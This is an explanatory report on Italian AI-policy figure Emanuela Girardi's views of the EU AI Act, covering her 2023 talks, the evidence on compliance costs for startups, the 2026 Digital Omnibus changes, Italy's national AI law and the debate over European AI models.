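# Emanuela Girardi's views on the EU AI Act and its implementation

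## Who Emanuela Girardi is and what the AI Act does

Emanuela Girardi is an Italian expert on AI policy. She founded Pop AI, a non-profit that explains artificial intelligence to the general public, and sat on the expert group that prepared Italy's first national AI strategy. In 2023 she became president of Adra, the European association for AI, data and robotics. She has commented publicly on the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it came into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, sets detailed requirements for some others and leaves most uses alone. The two fullest records of her views on the Act date from the autumn of 2023, when the EU's institutions were still negotiating the text.

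### Her roles

Girardi came to AI from business. According to *Emanuela Girardi*, a biography from the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence (AIxIA), she has a degree in business administration from Bocconi University in Milan and a master's degree from the Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium. She worked first in mobile telephony, fibre broadband and video streaming, and then ran an Italian trading company in the car sector, where she introduced new digital technology. She had therefore worked at a company that buys technology before she began representing companies that build it.

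Pop AI, short for Popular Artificial Intelligence, dates from 2018, according to SIDO's *Emanuela Girardi*, a speaker page for a technology fair in Lyon. In October 2026, the magazine Vanity Fair Italia introduced Girardi as Pop AI's founder and president and quoted her warning that AI will in the long run replace people who do not know it, according to Zazoom's *Possiamo evitare l'intelligenza artificiale?* (2026).

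Soon after Pop AI was founded, Girardi joined a group of experts appointed by Italy's Ministry of Economic Development to draft a national AI strategy. The group's proposals came out in July 2020. Some biographies call her a co-author of the strategy, but AIM Congress' *Emanuela Girardi* states more exactly that she contributed to the drafting, since some thirty experts worked on the text. Several biographies also describe her membership in the present tense, but the role is best read as a past one because the ministry has not existed under that name since 2022.

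The founding date of the company AI Value is less clear. Adra's *Emanuela Girardi*, an undated profile, and IOT Solutions World Congress' *Emanuela Girardi*, the page for a talk she gave in May 2025, both list her as its founder and chief executive. EOSC Future's *Emanuela Girardi*, a speaker notice from September 2023, lists her other main roles but not this one. She may have founded the company after that notice, or she may have left it out.

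The same notice already calls Girardi president of Adra. Her predecessor, Marina Bill, a manager at the engineering group ABB, was president when the chief executive of a Spanish robot maker joined a newly elected board, according to PAL Robotics' *The AI, Data and Robotics Association*. This was very probably the election reported in Insight Centre's *Prof Ed Curry elected to board of AI, Data, Robotics Association (ADRA)* (14 March 2023). If so, Girardi became president between March and September of that year. She had previously been an ordinary board member.

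Adra's members have voted on the board again since then. In July 2025, the Swiss consultancy Martel Innovate announced that its head had won a seat, in *Dr Monique Calisti elected to ADRA Board of Directors*. Girardi remained president, and in December SPRINT Robotics (2025), an association for inspection and maintenance robots, reported that she had signed a cooperation agreement in that role. Adra planned another vote for its general assembly on 20 May 2026, according to its *Board of Directors Nomination*. The agenda of a meeting at the European Parliament on 30 June still listed her as president. She therefore led Adra until at least the middle of 2026 and, because the election was so recent, has probably continued to do so. The Vanity Fair description from October mentions her role at Pop AI, which doesn't show whether she still led Adra.

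She also teaches AI and sustainable development at the Politecnico di Torino and is vice president of the Italian branch of the Internet Governance Forum, a discussion forum that the United Nations promotes. She sits on the advisory board of CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories and one of the five bodies that created Adra.

### What Adra is

Five associations founded Adra, the AI, Data and Robotics Association, on 21 May 2021: BDVA for the data industry, euRobotics for robotics, and CAIRNE, ELLIS and EurAI for AI research. Adra's *Shaping innovation* describes the association's purpose as being the private side of a public-private partnership with the Commission within Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027. Adra and the Commission signed a memorandum of understanding on 23 June 2021, according to INESC-ID, a Portuguese research institute that later joined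 the association.

The memorandum provides for up to €1.3 billion each in public money and private investment. The Commission spends its share through calls for research proposals, in which universities and companies compete, and the private side commits to investing its own money in the same fields. Adra receives neither sum as a grant, but it helps decide what the research should be about. It publishes a Strategic Research, Innovation and Deployment Agenda, now in its fourth edition, with recommendations for the EU's future work programmes.

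Adra counts more than 180 member organisations, while INESC-ID puts the number at over 200. Members include large companies, start-ups, universities and research institutes, as well as public bodies and non-governmental organisations that use AI. Full members can vote in the general assembly, join topic groups, and use a matchmaking platform to find partners for EU funding calls.

Adra's June 2025 slides, *Accelerating European AI, Data, and Robotics sovereignty and competitiveness* (2025), describe the association as the Commission's primary partner for research and innovation in those three fields. Besides the aims in the title, the partnership seeks leadership in science and in the use of the technology. The programme for the June 2026 meeting, Adra's *From AI Dependency to Industrial Sovereignty*, gives a clearer sense of what sovereignty means here. It calls for European hardware and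 trustworthy European software, and it treats any attempt to copy the very large, energy-hungry models of foreign companies as a dead end. Girardi opened that meeting with Brando Benifei, one of the two MEPs who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, and then chaired a discussion among engineers and executives from Bosch, Airbus, PAL Robotics and two younger companies.

Girardi thus speaks for a body whose members develop AI and receive public research money, and whose recommendations bear on where that money goes. This is relevant when she talks about the burden of regulation or the need for investment, but it does not refute her. An argument about what the Act costs a start-up should be judged on the actual cost, whoever makes it. The members' interests may also differ. For example, a robot maker might want lighter duties, while a public authority that buys its software might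 prefer stricter ones.

Adra's positions are also distinct from her own. In an open letter about AI gigafactories, the very large computing centres that the EU plans to support, Adra (2026) asked the Commission to make open software standards a condition, so that no single foreign supplier could control them. That is the policy of an association with a board and voting members. As its president, she can be expected to defend it, but it is weaker evidence of what she thinks than something she has said or written under her own name.

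### How the Act works

The European Commission argues that a law is needed partly because it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a particular decision. A person who has lost a job or a public benefit because of that decision may then be unable to show that the treatment was unfair. The Commission considers existing law insufficient for such cases, but it also holds that most AI systems pose little or no risk. Its public guide to the law, *AI Act*, therefore sets out four levels of risk.

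The top tier consists of practices that the Act bans, such as social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people by their behaviour and treats them worse for it in unrelated matters. Eight bans have applied since February 2025. A ninth, on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, applies from December 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, added this ban and postponed some of the Act's deadlines.

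The next level down is high risk. Software that sorts job applications is a typical case, because an error or bias in it can deprive someone of a livelihood. Credit scoring, exam marking and the safety components of surgical robots are also high risk. Companies may sell such systems only if the systems meet requirements such as data quality, documentation and human oversight.

The third level, limited risk, mostly brings transparency duties. For example, a company that offers a chatbot must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. Everything else, such as a spam filter, counts as minimal risk, and the Act adds no duties specific to that level.

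The risk level depends mainly on how a system is used, and much less on its technology. The same language model can help write a birthday card, which the Act does not regulate, or rank job candidates, which makes the resulting system high-risk. This approach works well as long as a system has an identifiable purpose. Developers sell the models behind today's chatbots for almost any purpose, so the Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models. Their providers must document how they built the model, give the necessary information to companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk, must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵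 arithmetic operations. A company that builds a model into a hiring tool has the high-risk duties for that tool.

### From proposal to law

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, must both agree to an EU regulation like the AI Act. Each first settles its own version of the Commission's proposal, and the three institutions then negotiate a common text. Once in force, a regulation binds directly in every member state, though a state may add a national law alongside it, as Italy did with Law 132/2025. Girardi's two main documents both date from the negotiations.

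| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council agrees on its version |
| 14 June 2023 | The Parliament votes for its version |
| **20 September 2023** | **Girardi speaks in Madrid** |
| **15 November 2023** | **Date on Girardi's slides for Italy's Chamber of Deputies** |
| 8–9 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a political agreement |
| 13 March 2024 | The Parliament approves the final text |
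| 21 May 2024 | The Council approves it |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |

In the autumn of 2023, "the AI Act" could mean any of three texts. All three graded AI systems by risk, but they differed considerably on general-purpose models. The Commission's original draft, from 2021, had no chapter on them. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the Parliament's version of June 2023 included specific duties for the developers of large models. In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments resisted such binding rules and preferred codes of conduct, and the question stayed open until the December agreement. A remark Girardi made in those months about risk levels can fairly be compared with the current law, but one about general-purpose models needs more care because those rules were not yet final.

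### The two slide decks

The Madrid talk was part of a symposium held by EOSC Future, a project to build a shared European cloud for research data. EOSC Future announced her theme as the potential impact of AI on research, and her listeners were mostly people who run or use scientific infrastructure. The second deck is on file with the labour committee of the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Italy's parliament. The committee was then holding an inquiry into AI and the labour market. Neither occasion was primarily about the AI Act, which may explain why a point about the law is brief or missing. A missing point does not mean that she thought it unimportant.

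Slides are reasonably good evidence of which topics a speaker chose to present, in what order, and with what terms and figures. The Chamber's deck is slightly better evidence of this, because she gave it to legislators who could consult it afterwards. But slides leave out what the speaker said aloud, including most of the reasoning. If a slide has the words "costs for small firms" on it, a reader can't tell from the slide whether the speaker believes the costs are too high, is reporting other people's complaint, or put the phrase up in order to answer it.

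Quotations raise a similar problem. Girardi may well agree with a passage she shows from a Commission document or a consultancy's forecast, but attributing that view to her requires support from her own words. Abbreviations can also mislead. In her Italian slides, "GPT" stands for general-purpose technology, a technology such as electricity that can change a whole economy. A reader who took it for the GPT in ChatGPT would mistake a claim about economic history for one about a single product.

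A point that she made in both decks, to scientists in September and to legislators in November, is stronger evidence of her views than a line on one slide. A statement in full sentences, in an interview or a signed article, is stronger still. Both decks predate the final text by months, so neither can show what she later thought of the law that the Parliament and the Council adopted in 2024.

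## Rules graded by risk, and what they cost companies

Girardi's fullest treatment of the AI Act is her Madrid talk of September 2023. She had twenty minutes at the end of the opening session (EOSC Symposium, *Opening Plenary*, 2023) and brought 27 slides. The slides are the best written record of her argument, because the organisers' report (EOSC Association, 2023) mentions her keynote on the rapid development of AI applications but gives no detail of her remarks on the law.

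### The argument of the Madrid talk

Girardi (2023), in *Regulating AI in the EU and impacts on the research sector*, started from the claim that AI is a general-purpose technology and the strategic technology of the future. She supported this with figures from Stanford University's AI Index, including a count of 62 countries with a published AI strategy. She then compared three approaches on a slide headed "Global AI race". China aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. (The slide dates this aim to 2016, but the Chinese government published the plan in July 2017.) In the second approach, big technology companies drove innovation. This must refer to the United States, although the slide's text doesn't name it. Europe's approach was "trustworthy & humancentric AI".

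Girardi described the Act as an application of the principle of proportionality, which in EU law means that a measure may go no further than its aim requires. The Act's four risk levels put the principle into practice.

The same slide includes the sentence "On AI, trust is a must, not a nice to have", without attribution. Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, said it on 21 April 2021, the day the Commission proposed the Act, according to the European Commission's *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021). The slide's next line, about new global norms for AI that people can trust, closely follows Vestager's next sentence. Girardi probably found both lines apt, since trust is a theme throughout the European part of her talk, but they present the Commission's case for its own proposal rather than her assessment of the law.

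She then asked what the Act would mean for European research, companies and innovation. She answered with one sentence about research and two figures from a survey of startups. According to the survey, 33% of startups' products could count as high-risk, and two thirds of respondents expected the Act to harm AI innovation in Europe. A later slide mentions only a balance between regulation and innovation. In the remaining slides, she called for stronger links between research and industry and presented Adra. None of these slides lists a duty she wanted removed or a use of AI she thought the Commission had classified wrongly.

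### The survey behind her figures

Both figures come from the *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022), which appliedAI, a Munich-based initiative that promotes the use of AI, ran with AI associations from several countries. Between mid-October and mid-November 2022, 113 startups and other AI developers in Austria, France, Germany, Poland, Sweden and the Netherlands completed a questionnaire. Fifteen venture capital firms answered a separate one. appliedAI cites a count of about 1,600 AI startups in Europe in 2019, so the survey reached roughly one in fourteen. The sample was not random, since the associations passed the questionnaire on and companies worried about the law had more reason to fill it in.

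To find the share of high-risk products, appliedAI asked each company about its most important use of AI: "in which risk class of the AI Act is it going to fall?" Companies could answer prohibited, high-risk, subject to an information duty, low or minimal risk, or "I am not sure". About 33% chose high-risk and 15% were unsure, according to the French magazine ActuIA. The survey's summary gives a range of 33–50% because the upper end counts nearly all the unsure companies as high-risk. Girardi's slide uses the lower figure and matches a heading in the full report, which gives only the 33%.

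The Commission had estimated in 2021 that 5–15% of AI applications would be high-risk. The survey's 33% is more than double the top of that range, but the two figures measure different things. The Commission's estimate covers all AI applications, including many harmless ones inside ordinary software, while appliedAI counted startups by their most important product. The respondents also classified themselves, and about a third of them had not heard of the Act before. They were judging a draft, whereas the final Act exempts some systems in sensitive areas if they pose no significant risk, for example because they only perform a narrow procedural task. The 33% is therefore a reason to doubt that the Commission's estimate holds for startups, but it is weak evidence about AI in the economy as a whole.

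The claim about two thirds is weaker. Girardi copied it accurately from a page heading in the survey, but appliedAI had asked "What impact do you foresee for your company" and how the company would respond, not about innovation in Europe. Respondents could choose several answers, and the total was 142. About half expected the Act to slow their development work. The share considering ending AI development or moving it abroad is 12% on one page and 16% on another. Adding the two shares gives roughly two thirds. About 16% expected the Act to help their business. It would be more accurate to say that most of the startups surveyed expected the Act to hinder their own work.

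### What the Act means for research

Girardi wrote to the researchers in her audience that "EU institutions assure us" the Act applies only to commercial uses of AI and does not restrict scientific research. She did not vouch for this herself.

In September 2023 the promise had a basis in the drafts. The MEP Eva Maydell told EuroTech Universities (2023), an alliance of technical universities, in an interview that the Parliament's version exempted research, testing and development before a system reaches the market. She said that the Council had made similar changes and that she hoped the exemption would survive the negotiations.

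Article 2 of the final Act excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also excludes research, testing and development on any other system before it goes on the market or into use. This second exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions. A university group that builds a CV-ranking model to study discrimination is therefore outside the Act, but the Act's rules on real-world testing apply if the group tries the model on real applicants at a partner company.

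The other half of the promise, that the Act covers only commercial uses, is too broad. The Act also applies to organisations that put a system into service for their own purposes, whether or not they seek a profit. A public university that uses AI to decide on admissions is using a high-risk system, as a private college would be. The research exemption covers what scientists study, but not the software their employer uses to select students or staff.

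Dirk Hovy, a computer scientist at Bocconi University, still expected some extra work for researchers. In *What does the EU AI Act mean for Research?* (Hovy, 2023), he argued that more paperwork might make Europe less attractive for AI research, but that better documentation would probably make the research more thorough. He wrote this two weeks after the political agreement, before the final wording was available. Under that wording, the paperwork mainly affects projects on their way to becoming products.

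### A hiring tool and a chatbot

When rules are graded by risk, one company can have products at two levels. For example, an Italian firm with about 50 employees might sell a program that ranks job applications and a chatbot that answers customers' questions on shops' websites. Both may run on the same language model from an outside supplier.

The ranking program is high-risk, and it can't use the exemption for harmless systems, since it assesses individual people. Before selling it, the firm must:

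- identify the risks, such as bias against older applicants, and reduce them;
- check that its training and test data suit the purpose;
- write technical documentation, and instructions for the employers who buy the program;
- build in logging and a way for a person to overrule the ranking;
- test accuracy and security;
- set up a quality management system, meaning written procedures for development, testing and complaints;
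- assess whether the program meets the requirements, declare that it does, and register it in an EU database.

After the sale, the firm must monitor how the program performs and report serious incidents. Employers who use it also have duties, including human oversight and telling applicants about the system. Startups in the appliedAI survey considered risk management and data quality the hardest technical requirements, and documentation and human oversight more manageable.

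The firm has far fewer duties for the chatbot. It must tell customers that they are talking to a machine and mark the generated text in a form that software can detect. The notice costs very little. Marking is more work, though the firm may be able to use a method from its model supplier. But if a customer turned the chatbot into a tool for interviewing and scoring job applicants, the new purpose would make it high-risk, and the customer would take on the duties of its provider.

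Most of the cost therefore comes from the ranking program, and much of it doesn't depend on how many customers the firm has. A 2021 study for the Commission estimated the first-year cost at €216,000 to €319,000 for one high-risk product in a company of 50 people. The lower figure is about 11% of annual sales if our firm sells €2 million a year, and about 0.1% for a competitor that sells €200 million. In TechRound's *Experts Comment*, the lawyer Maria Mohonea points out that someone who builds a hiring tool alone faces the same high-risk duties as a global company, though she considers the framework broadly right. The Act does offer small firms some relief, such as simpler documentation and lower fees.

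Much of the expense depends on whether the firm already has a quality management system. The appliedAI questionnaire quoted the Commission's estimates as €193,000 to €330,050 for a company without one and €159,000 to €202,000 for a company with one. Our firm also avoids the fee for an outside inspector because it can assess the ranking program itself. Of the sensitive uses that the Act lists, only biometric systems currently require an outside assessment.

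### Whether the cost concern has held up

Web searches in Italian and English found no statement by Girardi on the December 2023 agreement, the rules for general-purpose AI models, technical standards or the Digital Omnibus. Later evidence can therefore show whether her concern was justified in 2023, but not whether she still has it.

The best evidence on the number of high-risk companies is *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a 2026 study by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, a sister organisation of appliedAI. The institute collected public descriptions of 2,451 uses of AI at 628 German startups. A language model classified the uses under the final Act, and people with legal expertise reviewed the results. Of the 559 startups that the institute could classify, 25.4% had at least one high-risk use, 26.3% had transparency duties and 48.3% had neither. This method is better than the 2022 survey's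 because it doesn't rely on companies to classify themselves. However, it counts each startup by its riskiest use, and the startups had about four uses each, so the share of uses that are high-risk must be lower than 25% unless the high-risk startups had unusually many. Girardi's 33% was probably somewhat too high, but the study supports her basic point that the Act would affect many startups.

There is much less evidence on the cost per company. In the 2022 survey, half of the 63 companies that answered the cost question gave a figure between €160,000 and €330,000. appliedAI presented this as agreement with the Commission's estimate. But the questionnaire had shown respondents that estimate just before asking for their own, so many may have repeated it. No company has yet had to meet the high-risk requirements, so every figure for the cost of meeting them is a forecast.

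Some of the costs companies complain about come from other laws. appliedAI interviewed a healthcare startup that was developing software to predict dangerous pressure in patients' brains. The startup expected certification under the existing medical device rules to cost €300,000 to €400,000 and take about a year. It had already abandoned another project because privacy law prevented hospitals from sharing the data. The AI Act added uncertainty, and the startup was considering leaving healthcare for music and other creative work.

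Investors in the 2022 survey expected high-risk startups to attract less money, but the 2026 study found no difference in private funding between the risk levels. The study cautions that this finding is only descriptive and that investors may not have taken the costs into account yet.

Industry associations have pressed the cost argument hardest. In *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), the trade association DIGITALEUROPE called for more time because standards and guidance were missing. It also wanted legislators to examine afterwards whether the Act works in practice. The European AI Forum, which represents AI companies, called the Commission's plan to postpone the high-risk duties promising. Its president, Daniel Abbou, also contributed to the 2022 survey. These statements are good evidence of what the industry wants, but they don't measure compliance costs.

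Supporters of the Act reply that clear rules create trust, which attracts customers. Vestager argued in 2021 that the rules would help keep the EU competitive. Alessio Butti, the Italian government's undersecretary for innovation, made a similar case for Italy's own AI law when he told Da Rold in *Butti* that startups can grow if the rules are certain. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *AI and defence*, the Oxford professor Mariarosaria Taddeo defends regulation itself and says the problem is bureaucracy, which she would streamline.

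The reply is plausible for our Italian firm. A large employer may hesitate to buy a ranking program that could expose it to discrimination claims, and an official declaration with documented tests could reassure it. But the declaration can only do so if both the firm and the employer know what the law requires. The healthcare startup said that hospitals' legal departments preferred to do nothing rather than risk a mistake. Unclear rules can therefore reduce demand, and for several years the high-risk rules have lacked the technical standards that would clarify them.

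The EU's legislators have accepted part of the complaint. In the Digital Omnibus on AI, officially *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they state that compliance has been more burdensome than expected, and they attribute this to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities and inspection arrangements. This supports Girardi's concern about cost. It also supports Taddeo's diagnosis, because the legislators blame poor preparation and not the grading of rules by risk.

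### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and it came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most high-risk duties were due to begin. It mainly postpones those duties. The Commission had wanted to tie the new start date to when standards became available, with a latest possible date, but the Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates. The law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) stresses that the transparency duties kept their original date. The exception is a short delay for marking AI-generated content, which covers only systems already on the market before 2 August 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains.

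| Date | What applies | Effect on the Italian firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, including marking for new systems | The chatbot must identify itself as a machine |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking for systems already on the market; new bans on sexual images without consent and child abuse material | An older chatbot's text must have a machine-readable mark |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties in listed areas such as hiring, credit and education (originally 2 August 2026) | The ranking program must meet the full requirements |
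| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (originally 2 August 2027) | None |

The Omnibus also lightens some duties. It lets all small and medium-sized companies, not only those with fewer than ten employees, use a simplified quality management system, which reduces one of our firm's largest expenses. Companies must still take measures to help their staff learn about AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff know enough. The Omnibus extends several forms of help for small companies to somewhat larger ones, so that a growing firm doesn't lose all of that help at once. It also narrows the definition of a safety component, which should keep some industrial software out of the high-risk level.

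Another change, listed in the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), is a larger enforcement role for the AI Office, the Commission's department for the Act. More companies can now process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions. The Act's requirements for machinery will move into the EU's machinery law so that manufacturers don't have to follow two sets of rules.

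The requirements for our firm's ranking program are otherwise almost the same as before. The firm has sixteen more months to meet them and may save money on its quality management system. Under a rule for existing products, if the firm sells the program before 2 December 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design afterwards, it can generally keep selling that version without meeting the new requirements. This rule is more useful to a manufacturer whose product stays the same for years than to a software company that regularly rebuilds its model.

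## Competitiveness, investment and Italy's part

In Madrid, Girardi asked what the AI Act would mean for European companies. Her slides for the Chamber of Deputies two months later covered what Italy should do about AI and didn't mention the Act by name. She thought Italy could leave regulation to others.

### What she told the deputies

Girardi (2023) cited a forecast that generative AI could affect more than 40% of occupations within three years, and a Harvard Business School experiment in which consultants who used GPT-4 worked 25% faster. She concluded that higher qualifications don't protect people from losing work, and then discussed how Italy should govern the change.

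Girardi wrote on one slide that Italy should not focus on regulation. She considered it important, but "there is Europe for that", and bodies such as the G7 and the OECD were already working on it too. She added, "Non si può regolamentare in Italia" ("one cannot regulate in Italy"). She may have meant that Italy lacked the legal power, or that national rules make little sense for a technology that companies sell across borders. She still didn't want the government to stand aside, and ended the slide, in capitals, with a call to govern how people develop and use AI.

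Girardi thought Italy had played no significant international role in AI because its governments had never made it a priority. She complained that they had produced three AI strategies but no plan for carrying them out. She had probably helped to write one of the three. Italy also had no national AI institute, no AI ministry, no AI team in government and no dedicated budget, which she thought should be billions of euros.

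Most of her remedies concern skills. She wrote that small companies and public offices lacked people who could introduce AI, and that Italy was not doing enough about it. She proposed a "Piano industria 6.0", a name that echoes Industry 4.0, Italy's programme of tax credits for new factory technology. Under her plan, a company would have to train its employees in AI to qualify for public money. She also wanted a plan to bring AI experts into the public administration, with the United States as a model. She wanted the state to work out how many specialists the country needs, attract students to the right degrees and train teachers.

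Tying training to equipment subsidies would reach companies that already want public money, but it would do little for small workshops that never apply, and small companies were among those Girardi worried about.

Italy had 1,090 deaths at work in 2022, and Girardi suggested that Italian factories use sensors and AI to recognise dangerous situations and stop machines before an accident. Under the AI Act, such software may be a safety component, which can make it high-risk.

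### Italy's own AI law

Italy's Law 132/2025, published in the Gazzetta Ufficiale as *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), sets principles for the research, testing, development and use of AI. It made Italy the first member state with a comprehensive law to complement the AI Act, according to *Le norme italiane sull'Intelligenza Artificiale* (2025), a note by the law firm Bird & Bird.

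Some of the Italian law's provisions exist because the AI Act requires every member state to name enforcement authorities and set penalties for violations. Italy gave inspection powers to the National Cybersecurity Agency and put the Agency for Digital Italy in charge of notifications and supervised testing. According to slides on the law by the public-sector union Cisl Fp (2026), courts and officials must interpret the Italian law in line with the Act, and the government can amend older Italian laws that don't fit the Act.

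Other provisions were Italy's own choice. More followed in September 2026 with Legislative Decree 160. Fragala writes in *Italy's AI framework* that the decree covers police use of AI, criminal sanctions, company liability and civil lawsuits.

| Measure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Authorities to enforce the AI Act | The AI Act requires them |
| Penalties for breaking the Act | The AI Act requires them and caps the fines |
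| Supervised testing of new systems | The AI Act requires it |
| A national AI strategy every two years, with annual monitoring in Parliament | Italy added it |
| €1 billion for start-ups and small technology companies | Italy added it |
| An observatory on AI and work | Italy added it |
| Rules for AI in healthcare, courts and public offices | Italy added them |
| Rules on police use (2026 decree) | Partly the AI Act: a state that allows live facial recognition in public must pass a law on it |
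| Criminal sanctions, wider company liability, evidence rules for civil cases (2026 decree) | Italy added them |

*In G.U. la nuova legge italiana sull'intelligenza artificiale*, a note from the Sondrio bar association, states that the law creates no duties beyond the European ones. This is true of the requirements for AI systems themselves, but a company can face new liability even if the requirements for its product stay the same. For example, the Italian firm with the hiring tool would build the same ranking program for customers in Milan and Munich, but in Italy it must also be able to prove that its safeguards work, with complete and current documents that it can produce in a dispute.

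The government argues that national rules help such companies. Undersecretary Butti told Da Rold that the law gives businesses a clear and stable framework, predictable timetables and defined responsibilities. He expects it to guide investment and to shorten a small company's route from prototype to market. The argument is most convincing where EU law leaves a gap. The EU shelved a planned directive on liability for harm caused by AI, as Csernatoni (2025) notes in *The EU's AI Power Play*. National law therefore has to do more to settle who pays when an AI system causes damage, and a company may well prefer a written rule to years of court cases.

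Butti's claim of stability is weaker. A company that studied the law when it took effect in October 2025 had to wait almost a year for the decree on sanctions and evidence. If all 27 member states added rules of this kind, companies would also lose part of the benefit of a single European law. In *Supporting the development and use of trustworthy AI*, Benifei counts that uniformity as an advantage over the United States, where a start-up may face a different AI law in each state. His point supports Girardi's preference for European rules.

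The AI Act requires Italy to legislate on some points and leaves it free to do so on others, including much of criminal law. If Girardi meant that Italy had no power to regulate AI, later events have proved her wrong. Her position is easier to defend as advice about priorities. Nobody has yet shown that the Italian additions make companies more willing to invest, though the decree dates only from September 2026.

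The law addresses some of her complaints by requiring Italy to renew its strategy every two years and report on progress. Italy has also gained a national institute for industrial AI, AI4I in Turin. The €1 billion is closer to the scale she asked for, but it goes to young technology companies and also covers cybersecurity and other new technologies. It doesn't pay for AI experts in public offices or for training in ordinary firms.

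The opposition Democratic Party made a similar complaint about money in *DDL sull'intelligenza artificiale* (Deputati PD, 2025), published when the Chamber passed the bill by 136 votes to 94. The party also wanted more protection for workers and sensitive data.

### European models and Aleph Alpha

Girardi also asked the deputies to support European AI models. She wrote that Italian and European companies mostly used American generative models and that no good European alternative existed yet. These models invent facts and reproduce biases, so she thought it important to train some in Europe "on European values". That would take money, data, computing power, talent and large public-private partnerships.

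The strongest part of Girardi's argument for building models in Europe is dependence, which she put under the heading of strategic autonomy. If an American company raises its prices or the US government restricts exports, European customers need another model to switch to, and the AI Act can't guarantee that one exists. Bias is a weaker reason. Developers do choose the training data and the languages they test, but the Act applies to any company that sells its models in the EU, so Europe can pursue some of its values by law, whoever builds the model. Invented facts are a poor reason, since a model trained in Germany can produce them as easily as one trained in California.

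Adra made a similar case as an association in June 2025. In its slides, it described foundation models (the large general models behind many AI products) as critical infrastructure. It recommended that public bodies buy European AI and that investment keep ownership and control in the EU.

Girardi's example of a successful partnership was Aleph Alpha, a model developer in Heidelberg. It was an obvious choice at the time, because nine days before the date on her slides the company had announced a funding package of more than $500 million, backed by large German companies.

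Aleph Alpha did not become the European alternative she wanted. In May 2025, Csernatoni listed it with the French developer Mistral as a promising company that struggled against American rivals for lack of capital. The Chinese financial news site 中财网 reported in *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026) that the company had earned less than €1 million in 2023 and later moved from developing leading models to software that helps customers integrate AI. It still released a language model for public administration and industry, Kolibri, in October 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Aleph Alpha* (2026).

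By then, Aleph Alpha had agreed to merge with Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models to businesses. They signed the contract on 16 September 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*). The new company will keep Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin (Deutscher, 2026; Soltys, 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*). Heidelberg will become a research centre. The German retailer Schwarz Group plans to invest €500 million. Regulators still had to approve the merger when the companies signed.

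The merger would give European customers a non-American supplier backed by a German investor and German computing centres. But Canada would share control, so this is less than the European autonomy Girardi had in mind. Aleph Alpha's difficulties support her point that such companies need a lot of money. Mistral is now the better example of a European developer. It raised €3 billion in September 2026, at a valuation of more than €21 billion.

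### Physical AI

At a trade fair in Barcelona on 13 May 2025, Girardi gave a keynote on physical AI, meaning AI that runs inside robots, vehicles and machines. According to the abstract, IOT Solutions World Congress' *Physical AI and Europe's Future in the Global AI Race* (2025), Europe's lead in robotics and industrial automation could become a major advantage as AI moves into such equipment. The abstract also describes the Commission's plan to mobilise €200 billion of investment as an opportunity.

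This strategy has a practical advantage over competing with American chatbots, because European robot makers already have factories, customers and data from machines in use. But Csernatoni warns that Europe's lead in advanced robotics will shrink without investment.

The abstract lists three obstacles: gaps in standards, security risks and AI's energy use. It doesn't mention the AI Act. The gaps could be the Act's missing technical standards, but they could also be the lack of international standards for generative AI in robots, which Adra's slides from the following month describe as an opportunity for European manufacturers. Abstracts are also written to promote talks, so the omission is only weak evidence of what she thought about the Act.

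### What holds Europe back

Philip Meissner, a professor of strategy, puts much of the blame on regulation. In ESCP Business School's *Can Europe regulate AI without falling behind?* (2026), he argues that Mistral has succeeded despite the rules and that the AI Act has not made Europe stronger, since the United States and China still lead. Their lead proves little about the Act, because both countries were ahead before it existed and its high-risk duties still don't apply.

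Meissner has a better argument about companies' use of AI. Only about one in five EU businesses uses it, and he attributes part of the hesitation to confusion about what the law allows. He says discussions of AI start with lawyers in many European companies, and more often with engineers elsewhere. He also blames energy prices, which in his example are about twice as high as in the United States.

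Csernatoni, who writes for the think tank Carnegie Europe, considers underfunding, divided markets and foreign infrastructure the main obstacles. AI companies in the EU attracted $8 billion in venture capital in 2023, compared with $68 billion in the United States. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold nearly 70% of the European cloud market, and the largest European provider has 2%. She takes the investment figures from a 2024 report on EU competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, who also called for less regulation.

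She concedes that Europe's reputation for strict rules, deserved or not, puts off founders and investors. If so, regulation causes part of the funding gap. The appliedAI Institute's finding that funding didn't differ between risk levels doesn't rule this out, because a bad reputation could deter investors from European start-ups at every risk level.

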